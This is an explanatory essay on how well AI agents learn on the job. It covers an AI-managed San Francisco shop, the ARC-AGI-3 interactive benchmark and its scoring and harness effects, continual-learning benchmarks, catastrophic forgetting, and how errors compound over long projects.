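A New York Times reporter who visited Andon Market in April found empty front windows, no signs and no price tags. The stock included two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles, according to the report, which The Star carried as *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* was more favorable, comparing the store to a normal small gift shop, but also described the selection as slightly off.

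SFGate's reporter described much the same jumble five months later, and was the only customer in the shop when they arrived on a sunny weekday afternoon. A manager who kept perfect records and was strict about discounts could still fill a shop with things nobody needs. Luna's more serious failure was not noticeably changing the shop in response to months of weak sales.

Part of the explanation may be that agents have difficulty acting without direct prompts, which Pandey reports the experiment has exposed. Luna can respond when a delivery is late or an employee asks for a day off, because it receives a message. But it isn't notified when people walk past the window without coming in, so it has to decide for itself to look into it.

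The agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial had a similar weakness. They were supposed to make as much money as possible in 72 hours, but they could pause themselves, and almost all of them spent most of their time paused. One model, Muse, was paused for more than 40 hours at a stretch.

### What a single shop can show

Nobody ran a second Andon Market with a human manager, the same rent and the same $100,000. New shops often lose money in their first months, so we can't tell from the missing $40,000 whether Luna did worse than a person would have, or by how much.

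Some features of the experiment also make the finances hard to interpret. SFGate's reporter could not buy a soda from the clerk and had to order it from Luna through a telephone receiver, which took longer. The store lead told Axios in April that the staff were not pushing sales. But press coverage and curiosity about an AI-run shop must have brought in some visitors that an ordinary gift shop would not have had.

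Even a single comparison shop would help only a little. Suppose the yearly profits of similar shops have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of $40,000. The gap between two shops would then have a standard deviation of about $57,000 from luck alone, so chance could easily produce a $50,000 difference between Luna and a human manager. With 20 shops of each kind, the standard deviation of the gap between the two averages would fall to about $13,000, and a $50,000 difference would be strong evidence of a real difference in performance.

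Even without a comparison shop, a single business can still show that a task is possible. Mona obtained Swedish permits and Luna hired staff, so current agents can do these things, at least with people nearby. A single business can also reveal the cause of a particular error, since Andon Labs can check what was in an agent's context when it placed an order.

Replacing the café's model allows a rough comparison of the two models, since the premises stayed the same. But Gemini had to set the café up, while its successor inherited the results and the customers' first impressions.

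According to ZenML, Andon Labs now tries to get around such problems with "digital clones", which copy the state of a real business into a simulation. Researchers can then test several models in the same situation as often as they like. This works well for testing whether an agent will reorder gloves it already has, but less well for testing whether a different selection of goods would have brought in more customers, because the simulation would have to predict how real shoppers would respond.

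## Learning an unfamiliar task from few attempts

Each attempt to find out what people in Cow Hollow would buy took Luna weeks and some of its money, so it could make only a few. A good shopkeeper in that position explores, perhaps by filling the window with presents one month and kitchenware the next. She guesses a rule from the sales, such as that passers-by buy presents. She then decides what to aim for next, plans her orders around it, and changes her mind if the presents stop selling.

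The ARC-AGI-3 test requires the same abilities in a much simpler setting. *ARC-AGI-3* groups them into exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution, which includes correcting course.

ARC Prize's two earlier tests mainly required modelling. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds for a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2. The winning program in 2020 solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on the first test and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. These puzzles provide all the evidence needed to solve them, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 the player has to gather it.

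### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, 110 of which ARC Prize keeps private. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and makes one move, by pressing a key or clicking a cell. Nothing changes between moves. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and avoid conventions such as green meaning "go". An AI model receives the grid as text, with a prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and has to discover what counts as winning.

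The player's first task is to find out which shape on the screen it controls. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) shows an agent doing this in a game with arrow keys. The agent's software assigned 80% confidence to the guess that a blue and orange square was the player's piece, and 75% to the guess that a yellow bar showed the moves left. The agent pressed "up" to test both guesses at once. An object moved by the width of one floor tile, and the display also changed.

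In the game ls20, a player who has got this far can move around the board but does not yet know how to win. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) explains that one object on the board changes the shape of a key, and the exit opens only when the key has the right shape. If the player runs out of moves first, the level starts again. The screen shows only coloured shapes, and "key" and "exit" are names used by people who have solved the game. Someone pressing arrows at random would win the first level about once in 355 attempts.

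Later levels keep the old rules and add new ones. The second level has pellets that restore used moves, and in the third the key's colour matters as well as its shape. Six of the 13 people who tried ls20 in ARC Prize's tests finished all seven levels.

In spring 2026, AI models failed at several points in this process. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes GPT-5.5 mistaking the game ls20 for Breakout, the old game of bouncing a ball against bricks, and wasting its moves by acting on that theory. In another game, Claude Opus 4.7 had noticed by its sixth move that one key turned a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the picture in the corner.

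Success could also mislead a model. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects into spaces of the right shape, but the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

### Counting the moves

An agent with unlimited moves can solve many levels of a game without understanding much about it. Rudakov and colleagues wrote a program that mapped every position it had reached and every move it had tried, without learning the game's rules. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in an early version of the test, with up to 96,000 moves allowed per game. A company could not run 96,000 experiments on its customers, so the test's scoring penalises this approach.

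According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the standard for each level is the median number of moves among the first-time players who finished it. Suppose five people finish a level in 18, 22, 30, 41 and 60 moves. The baseline is 30, and the agent's score is the baseline divided by its own number of moves, squared:

- 30 moves: (30/30)² = 100%
- 40 moves: (30/40)² = 56%
- 60 moves: (30/60)² = 25%
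- 25 moves: (30/25)² = 144%, which the rules reduce to 115%

Moves spent exploring count as much as moves spent winning, but reasoning between moves is not counted. ARC Prize stops an official run after five times the baseline number of moves, here 150, so an agent that finishes the level scores at least 4%.

Later levels count more toward the score for a whole game. In a seven-level game, the weights run from 1 to 7 and add up to 28. An agent that finishes only the first level can score at most 1/28, or 3.6%, and one that finishes all but the last can score at most 21/28, or 75%.

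At launch, ARC Prize contrasted AI scores below 1% with its finding that people could solve 100% of the games. The forum user momom2 called this "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had adjusted its measure until it gave a striking result. The criticism is partly right, because a game counted as solvable if at least two people finished it, usually out of about ten. ARC Prize's published results for the 25 public games add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts (42%). OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on these games. That was still far above any AI model's score in March, but it is a better figure than 100% for comparing a model with an ordinary person.

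### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize launched the full test in March 2026, and models from three companies scored above 97% by November.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Best score listed by ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
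| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the fair comparison as 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an eightfold increase in two months. Many news reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness.

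The two harnesses differ in what they keep in the model's context between moves. OpenAI's models write out private reasoning before they answer. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the problem OpenAI found with GPT-5.6 Sol in July to the standard harness, which discarded this reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but without its earlier reasoning it had to work out the game again each time.

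The harness also deleted the oldest material once the context passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the context held at most 42 screens, and a long game has many more. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

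ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra both ways at six levels of reasoning effort and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level, even with extra reasoning switched off. In the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the highest level, 17.5% at "low" and 35.2% with reasoning off. It probably did better there with reasoning off than at "low" because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

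ARC Prize told The Decoder that it leaves provider-specific settings out of its official scores so that every company's model is treated alike, and that it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this standard harness. But the human testers remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, so the harness that preserves reasoning gives the fairer comparison with people. It is also closer to what an employer would use, since OpenAI offers the same settings in its ordinary products. The lower score from the standard harness is still relevant to a three-year project, because no context could hold all the reasoning and the agent would have to choose what to write down.

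Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a harness built for this kind of game in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games with no change to their weights, though the harness's designers had supplied part of the method. A harness of this type can also fail on a new game. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game.

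### Fewer moves than people

With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI system that finished the games would need many more moves than a person to explore them, and that this gap would continue to distinguish people from machines. Programs that try everything still need many more moves. The best models tend either to miss a game's rules or to grasp them, and when they grasp them, they need about as few moves as people do.

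Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. In one game, the player changes the lengths of coloured bars by clicking on controls. Astra invented a shorthand for planning these changes. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" listed three changes in order, with 8 and 10 standing for colours. Another note listed the coordinates of each control next to its effect. These notes are useful because Astra writes the rule once and leaves out the thousands of cells that don't matter.

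When ARC Prize let Astra run code in a separate test, Astra wrote programs as it learned. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route finder, then added programs for fighting and for predicting the patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what it saw, which can reveal that an agent's theory of the game is wrong. The human testers had no such tools, so this test does not compare Astra's learning with theirs on equal terms.

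The human baseline is the median performance of people whom ARC Prize describes as "not selected for puzzle-solving experience or ability", so beating it doesn't show that a system learns faster than a good scientist. Astra also cost more per game than the human testers. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $342 each, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished.

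The price may fall. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that ran an open model on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's 2026 competition. The system learned each game through its context and its own files, where it recorded confirmed rules and rejected guesses.

### Whether practice on similar games explains the scores

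The training loop described earlier, in which a model practises on puzzles it generated itself, could also work with games. *ARC-AGI-3* warned at launch about training on lookalike games, and ARC Prize believes models had already been trained on lookalikes of the tasks in the two earlier tests, by accident or design.

The most detailed evidence concerns Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of the ARC-AGI-3 games became public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, his own private set of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a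 less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar games.

Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games, although it was far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, but by less.

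Other evidence suggests that practice doesn't explain everything. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, and checked that no two games were so similar that one short program could solve both. Zeng and colleagues also showed that older models could do much of the necessary reasoning when a harness organised it for them, though the public games are easier than the private ones. In July, Ethan Mollick showed GPT-5.6 Sol winning a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The model did cope with something new, but the game is a sequel, and the training data may well have included a lot about the original.

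Targeted practice probably contributed to Opus 5's scores, but the evidence about GPT-6 Astra is too indirect to tell. Even a well-practised model has to learn each private game's particular rules while playing. Practice can give it good first guesses, such as that a shrinking bar counts the remaining moves. People bring such guesses too, many of them from other video games. These guesses would be of little use in a gift shop, so a high score would be weaker evidence of how the model would learn there.

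### What the games leave out

ARC Prize does not call GPT-6 Astra AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize's games are small and closed-ended, and their rules involve no chance.

Learning is much faster when chance plays no part. In ls20, the same move from the same position always has the same result, so pressing a key once can establish what it does. In the energy-certificate business imagined earlier, two sales to 100 visitors were compatible with a true rate of either 1% or 4%. However efficiently the founder learns, she would need about 300 visitors to tell these rates apart with less than a 5% chance of error in each direction, treating seven or more sales as a sign of the higher rate.

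The games also give players clear feedback about the goal. Players don't know at first what counts as winning, but a designer has chosen a goal, and the game moves to the next level when they reach it. A drug team gets no comparable signal that it has picked the right target. Players can also restart a level after a mistake, losing some moves, but a drug team can't undo a harmful dose that a patient has taken.

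ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will be about inventing new ideas rather than applying known ones.

### Learning from little data outside games

People seem to learn many ordinary tasks from far less experience than AI systems do. A teenager usually learns to drive in under 100 hours, while self-driving cars have logged millions. A child of 13 has heard perhaps 100 million words, while developers train the largest language models on tens of trillions of tokens, on the order of 100,000 times as much.

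These comparisons exaggerate the gap between people and AI systems. The teenager has spent 16 years watching how objects and people move before she first drives, and we expect a self-driving car to have fewer accidents than she does. The language model learns law, programming and dozens of languages in addition to ordinary conversation. It is hard to say how much of the gap would remain after accounting for these differences.

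The comparisons also concern training from scratch, whereas GPT-6 Astra's results concern what a trained model can learn afterwards. A model that learns very slowly in training can still learn quickly in use, at least when its training has prepared it to do so.

Some researchers study the first kind of learning by keeping the training data small. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half. The network scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. An efficient method can therefore learn a lot from a thousand examples, though so far only within a narrow range of puzzles.

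*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) measured the second kind. The researchers took recordings of people playing 20 of the public ARC-AGI-3 games and identified 69 rules that recurred in them. A model watched each recording and predicted the next screen before every move. The researchers scored only the cells that a rule changed, because copying the previous screen would get 98.8% of all cells right.

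Onoda and colleagues' own model, WARC, is a small network trained on other games that adjusts its weights after every move. It learned half of the rules within 36 occurrences and 62% within 100. This was more than twice the share any rival learned, including Qwen3.8-Flash, a language model that had the game's history in its context but whose weights were fixed. When they froze WARC's weights, it learned few of the rules.

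The figure of 36 occurrences is high partly because of how "learned" is defined. A rule counts as learned only when the model's average accuracy, including all its early mistakes, stays at 70% or more. If a model got the first ten occurrences completely wrong and every later one right, the rule would not count as learned until the 34th. People are still much faster, at least on easy levels. They typically finish the first level of one game, vc33, in fewer than five moves, so they cannot have needed dozens of examples. GPT-6 Astra must also learn most rules quickly to finish levels in so few moves, so Qwen3.8-Flash's result does not show a general limit on learning from context.

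Onoda and colleagues also tested whether WARC had learned rules or memorised screens. After learning from one person's first level, it could predict many moves in other people's games that it had never seen. On the second level, where the layout was new, its accuracy fell slightly for key presses and much more for clicks. Some of what it had learned about clicking apparently depended on where things were on the first level.

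## Keeping what has been learned on the job

A player can forget the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game once it ends, but an employee who forgot each evening what she had learned that day would never get better at her job. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks language models are in roughly that employee's position. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that people are useful at work less because of raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their failures and make many small improvements. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage in the ten-domain test points to the same gap.

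Patel had spent more than 100 hours trying to get models to help produce his show, for example by tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated their work five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing what the audience liked and what he cared about. The models learned only within a session. When he wrote an essay with one and replaced its first few bad paragraphs with his own, its later suggestions improved, but the next session started from scratch. He guessed that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

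Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that something else limited models in most useful tasks. In software engineering, for instance, they could not yet match what a person does in three hours. This objection was fair in mid-2025, but it is weaker for models that work for days, because they have more time to learn things worth keeping.

Patel still holds that AI systems cannot do whole jobs as well as people if they can only pass text files from one session to the next. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* repeated this view in August 2026. He compares relying on such files to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once and leave notes for the next beginner. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) questioned why laboratories were training models in particular skills, such as using Excel, if a system that learns like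 a person was close. In 2025 he also gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032, but the 2026 essay gives no date.

### Five ways to keep a lesson

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has agents answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The database lists the prices of electronics in cents and all other prices in dollars, but the agents aren't told this. An agent that works it out while answering one question can keep the lesson for the next in several ways.

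| Method | What it stores | Where | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context | The full record of the work | Context | Processing the record repeatedly | The record outgrows the limit |
| Compaction | A summary of the record | Context | Writing summaries | The summary omits something important |
| Notes and retrieval | Selected lessons | Files | Writing, searching and upkeep | A note is out of date, or the agent doesn't find it |
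| Further training | Patterns from many examples | Weights, changed between jobs | Preparing examples and training | The model loses older skills |
| Updates during use | Patterns from the latest work | Weights, changed during the job | Running separate weights for each client | The model loses older skills or learns from its own mistakes |

Keeping everything in the context is the simplest method, but the amount of text to process grows quickly. If each question adds 10,000 tokens to the record, an agent that processes the whole record for each of 40 questions processes 8.2 million tokens in total, compared with 400,000 if it started afresh each time. Developers can reduce the computation by reusing earlier results. Even when the record fits in the context, a model may not use all of it well. Asawa and colleagues found that models relied too heavily on recent examples and neglected older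 ones that were still relevant.

Compaction saves space, but a summary such as "checked the price columns" would lose the rule about cents. Patel describes the coding agent Claude Code undoing an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

A note that "electronics prices are in cents" is short and can last for years, if the agent recognises that the lesson is worth writing down and finds the note when it matters. The note can also become wrong. Halfway through the database test, Asawa and colleagues renamed tables and changed the format of some columns, so the agent had to notice which of its beliefs no longer held. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory systems, cites a study in which a model kept consolidating its written memories. The memories helped at first but eventually made the agent perform worse than it did with no memory.

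With practice, models might get better at keeping what they learn. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online proposal, suggests training models to write notes and use them on later tasks, with a penalty for length so that the notes don't fill the context. Its author had not yet tested the idea.

Further training puts the lesson into the weights, where it takes up no context. The developer would turn the agent's records into many examples of correctly converted prices and train the model on them. Someone has to judge which records show good work, and that is much harder for a podcast clip than for a price. Greenblatt nevertheless thought that fairly simple training would have fixed Patel's transcript problem, and that nobody had yet turned it into an easy-to-use product. A contributor to *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of AI progress, expects developers to add a round of training on real work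 every week and later every day.

Other methods change the model's weights while it is working, as the small WARC network did after every move in ARC-AGI-3 games. In test-time training, the system trains on the material it is given, for example by predicting the next part of a document, and adjusts some of its weights. This amounts to continual learning only if the useful changes last. Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI presented in February 2026, uses a second network that reads a document and immediately produces a small set of extra weights, which approximate the effect of training the model on that document.

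Running a separate set of weights for each user is expensive, because a provider uses its chips efficiently when thousands of requests share the same weights. Patel estimates that serving one person with their own full set could be over 100 times less efficient. A large company with its own set would avoid most of that inefficiency if it had thousands of simultaneous requests.

### Catastrophic forgetting

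When new training badly damages what a model learned earlier, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. To see how it can start, suppose a model with three weights predicts how many days a laboratory takes to return results. It adds a weight shared by all laboratories to a weight for the particular laboratory. All three weights start at zero.

Laboratory A takes 10 days, so training raises the shared weight and A's own weight to 5 each. Laboratory B takes 2 days. The model predicts 5 + 0 = 5 for B, which is 3 too high, so training lowers the shared weight and B's own weight by 1.5 each. The prediction for B is now correct, but the prediction for A has fallen to 3.5 + 5 = 8.5. Laboratory A still takes 10 days, so the model has lost part of what it had learned about A.

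The three weights could fit both laboratories, for example with a shared weight of 5, a weight of 5 for A and a weight of −3 for B. Training would find a solution like this if it kept returning to A's results while learning B's. In a large model, many skills share the same weights, so a developer may need to repeat a wide variety of old material. *Continual Learning* (2023) explains that a model trained only on new data adapts to it too strongly, while retraining on everything takes too much computing power and memory. Developers can also freeze the original weights and train a small additional set, which limits the loss of old skills but also how much the model can learn.

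Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. They aim to build a system with a trillion weights, but have yet to show that the cure works at that size.

### Whether agents improve with experience

An agent's scores may rise over a series of tasks simply because the later tasks are easier. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system both with its history and with its memory wiped before every task. They measured the gain as

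gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points available, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context, gained an average of 25.4% across six kinds of work. It learned a good deal about forecasting sales but almost nothing about its opponents in poker or the patterns in a set of medical studies. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback that the answers were wrong.

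Asawa and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that plain history works better than dedicated memory systems. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with plain history, 7.8% with a notepad it maintained itself, and 8.6% with ACE, which builds up a playbook of lessons, at more than three times the cost. But it gained 20.2% with Mem0, which automatically extracts and retrieves memories, and the margins of error are wide. Each series also had only tens of tasks, which favours plain history because a short record fits in the context more easily.

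*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found little difference between keeping a history and keeping notes. Agents worked through 100 tasks in a field such as law or finance and received feedback after each one. For two models in three fields, the average score was 0.47 out of 1 when the agents started every task afresh. It rose to 0.57 both when they kept their history and when they maintained a library of written skills.

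Some of this improvement may have come from learning which answers the grader accepted. GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86% on healthcare questions with short fixed answers, and learning the expected format could explain part of that jump. New employees also have to learn how their manager likes things done, so this still counts as learning on the job, but it is an easy kind. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that written skills helped on tasks with a clear, reusable procedure but did much less for open-ended ones.

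The gains can also be mostly in speed. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents three to five related machine-learning problems in a row, such as forecasting electricity use, with 30 minutes for each. One version of each agent kept its conversation and files from one problem to the next, while the other started afresh every time. An agent's score on a problem was the value of its best solution so far, averaged over the 30 minutes. A solution worth 80 points therefore scores 64 if the agent finds it after 6 minutes and 40 if it finds it after 15.

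| Agent | Gain from history, averaged over the half hour | Gain from history in the final result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

The agents with a history led by an average of 24 points after a quarter of the time, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. They mostly benefited from producing a working solution sooner, by about nine minutes in Kimi K3's case. After Qin and colleagues subtracted this head start and the quality of the first solution, no agent had an advantage left. The agents seemed to have become familiar with the work environment without becoming better at research. However, three to five half-hour problems may be too few to make anyone a better researcher, and Qin and colleagues ran most of the comparisons only once.

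Experience sometimes did harm, as some agents applied an earlier lesson too broadly and stopped considering alternatives. In a separate test, Qin and colleagues wiped the agents' memories but gave them cards summarising earlier experiments. Relevant cards improved the first solution for three of four models, compared with cards from unrelated problems, but did not reliably improve the final solution.

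Longer professional projects are harder still. *Continual Learning Exam* (CLE Team, 2026) contains 120 series of five assignments, each building on earlier ones. In one series, the agent maintains a processor design for a chip company. It lists the bug fixes the design needs, investigates a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks security and finally writes correction notices for customers. To move on to the next assignment, an agent must satisfy every item on the current one's checklist, which averages 27 items.

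The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 28 of the 120 five-assignment series (23%), even though it could revise each failed submission once after feedback. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment would complete 24% of the series, so the low completion rate does not by itself show that the agent got worse as the work went on. The CLE Team did not run the agents with their memories wiped between series, so the scores can't be used to measure how much experience helped. The harness did affect the scores, since the same six models, with one revision allowed, passed an average of 28% of assignments with one harness and 17% with another.

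None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and newer models may use their history better. The experiments also relied on context and files, so they don't show how much agents would gain if their weights changed too.

People at the AI companies disagree about how hard that change will be. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. But Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel. Agents from Anthropic and OpenAI still worked with fixed weights in the tests that Qin and colleagues and the CLE Team published in autumn 2026.

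### Sharing lessons between copies

When a human consultant learns something from a project, her colleagues benefit only if she explains it to them, and some of her skill is hard to put into words. Copies of a model can share a folder of notes. A developer could also train one model on the records of all the copies and then distribute the new weights. Patel thinks a system that learned on the job this way might soon become superintelligent in practice, because it would be learning every job at once.

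Pooling what copies of an AI learn is most useful for rare events. Suppose a problem arises in one of every 1,000 consulting projects. A consultant who does 20 projects a year would encounter it about once in 50 years. If 1,000 copies each do one project, the chance that at least one encounters it is 63%, and with 5,000 copies it is 99%. Another 5,000 copies would barely raise that chance. Patel also expects diminishing returns, and in a passage quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site he doubts that the millionth AI consultant would see much that the others had missed.

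Combining weights that have changed separately is harder than combining notes. Clients may also object, since a company that pays an agent to find out why its customers leave will not want a rival's agent to have the answer. And if copies learn from everyone they work with, a user who deliberately teaches one of them something false or harmful could affect them all.

### Whether notes can replace changes to the weights

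Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that notes and long contexts will never be enough for continual learning. Language models get much of their ability from imitating human text. Byrnes imagines a model trained to imitate another program that starts out bad at the video game Breakout and improves over a million rounds of training. The program improves because its weights change, but the model's weights are fixed after training, so it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes using only its context and temporary calculations based on it. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice, and concludes that imitating a learner can teach a model what the learner ended up doing but not how to keep learning as the learner would.

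Byrnes applies the same reasoning to understanding. He predicts that a language model trained on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context, could not solve difficult problems that go beyond the books. A model produces each token by passing the context through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the results of earlier ones. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices and matrix multiplication, and Byrnes thinks the model would run out of layers before it got that far. For the next token, it would start again with the same weights. A student who reads the books for months changes as she learns, so she can later understand pages that meant nothing to her at first.

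One respondent objected that a model can work in stages by writing down its reasoning. Once it understands matrices well enough to explain them clearly, it can read that explanation and build on it to understand the next idea. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain clear explanations, and adding the model's own only makes the textbook longer. The respondent replied that training could teach a model to write explanations suited to how it processes text, and to try another when one fails. This seems possible, since textbook authors write for people, but nobody in the discussion could point to a model that had learned a whole field this way.

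GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games is some evidence against Byrnes's view, because its weights were fixed while it played. But each game has only a few rules, and the model could describe them with ideas it already had, such as controls, colours and patrols. Learning linear algebra requires many new ideas that depend on one another.

Most jobs may not require anything like that. The same respondent suggested that AI research could advance a long way using existing concepts from statistics and programming. The newsletter Interconnects goes further and argues that scaling up current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. This is fairly plausible for a shop or an accounting firm, where a new manager mostly has to learn facts about suppliers, customers and local habits, which can be kept in notes. A three-year search for a treatment is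 a harder case, because if the agent's experiments revealed a new disease mechanism, later work might depend on ideas that appear nowhere in its training.

The linear algebra experiment would distinguish between the two views, but Byrnes says nobody has done it. A developer would have to train a large model from scratch after removing from its training data everything that depends on linear algebra, including much of modern physics and computer science. If the model then solved new problems using only the textbooks and its own notes, Byrnes would be wrong. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the books might contain too little material for the model to learn from. The developer would therefore also need to train the weights of a second copy on the same books. The first copy's failure would support Byrnes's explanation only if the second copy succeeded.

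A company could run a cheaper version with its own private software, provided the software was complicated and unusual enough. Two copies of an agent would do the same work on it for six months, both keeping notes but only one also updating its weights. Each month they would face new problems that required combining several earlier lessons. Byrnes's view implies that the copy with fixed weights would stop improving while the other kept getting better. If the two improved equally, and did about as well as a newly hired programmer over the same six months, notes would be good enough for that job.

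## Staying on course through long work

An agent that kept perfect notes could still fail a long project, because every step is another chance to make a mistake. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the project, a 100-step project succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100), and a 1,000-step project succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

People also make mistakes, but they finish long projects because they catch most of their mistakes in time. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and repairs some of those mistakes, only the unrepaired ones do damage.

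| Share of mistakes repaired | Unrepaired mistakes per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that catches nine in ten of its mistakes can work ten times as long with the same chance of success. The table doesn't count the work of repairing those mistakes, though. A wrong unit is easy to fix if the agent notices it at the next step, but if it notices eighty steps later, it may have to redo all eighty. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong customer.

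At one step a minute, a three-year search for a treatment takes about 1.6 million steps. To have an even chance of finishing without a fatal mistake, an agent would have to average no more than one such mistake per 2.3 million steps. If it made mistakes in 1% of steps, and every uncorrected mistake were fatal, it would have to correct all but one in 23,000 of them. The requirement is less strict in real projects, where many mistakes only waste time or money, but the calculation shows why a small weakness in noticing errors matters so much.

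### How METR measures a time horizon

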